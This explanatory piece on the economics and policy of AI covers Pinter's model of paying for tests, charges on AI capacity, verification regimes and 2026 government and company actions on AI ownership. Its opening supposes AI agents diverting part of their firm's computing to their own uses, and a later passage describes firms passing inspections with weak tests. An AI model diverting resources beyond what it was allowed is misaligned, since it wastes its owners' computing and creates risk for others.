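In Pinter's model, people gain if firms pay for the tests by buying slightly less AI capacity. Suppose a firm has 100 units of computing and its agent diverts 5. If the firm instead buys 98 units and spends the savings on tests that reduce diversion to 3, it still gets 95 units of useful work, and its agent wastes less computing and creates less risk for other firms.

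A charge on AI capacity would encourage firms to buy less of it. In Pinter's two-sector economy, a small equal charge on both sectors raises human welfare in all 27 parameter combinations he tried, but the gain is tiny. In his main example, a charge of about 10 per cent of the cost of adding capacity is worth as much to people as a 0.047 per cent rise in consumption, or about $24 a year to a household that spends $50,000.

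A government could require firms to verify their agents, but it would have trouble judging the quality of the tests. A firm could satisfy an inspector with cheap tests that its agent always passed, and so have lower costs than a competitor that paid for good ones. Countries could also attract firms by accepting weak tests. Inspectors could make it harder for firms to rely on weak tests by choosing the tests themselves and keeping them secret.

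### What governments had done by late 2026

American states have gone further than Congress. Utah and several others have laws against AI personhood, and Virginia's lawmakers approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax directly on data centres' electricity use. Such a tax can raise money, but it doesn't change who owns the data centres.

The federal government has been buying shares in companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals since the start of President Trump's second term, at a cost of around $30 billion. In one, the government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of the chip maker Intel, a stake that was recently worth about $41 billion, after reaching $61 billion. Nobody manages these investments as a single fund. Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund within 90 days, but Reason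 reports that they had released no details by June 2026.

Officials also disagree about who should hold any shares in AI companies. According to TAG24, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put them in "Trump accounts" for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund. Bessent's plan is closer to universal basic capital on Trammell and Ho's scale. The accounts already exist, and The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the Treasury wants to enrol up to 60 million children automatically.

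According to TAG24, the Sanders bill has virtually no chance of passing. Senators Mark Kelly and Elizabeth Warren have proposed other ways to make technology companies contribute. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while many other AI rules would need more votes, so a tax may be easier to enact than a register of agents.

AI companies have made offers of their own. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). In October, Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares in a fund for public benefit if its shareholders agreed. Anthropic would own the fund, so this is closer to philanthropy than to public ownership. Elon Musk recommended giving shares directly to the public and promised every American child one share in SpaceX, then worth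 about $146.
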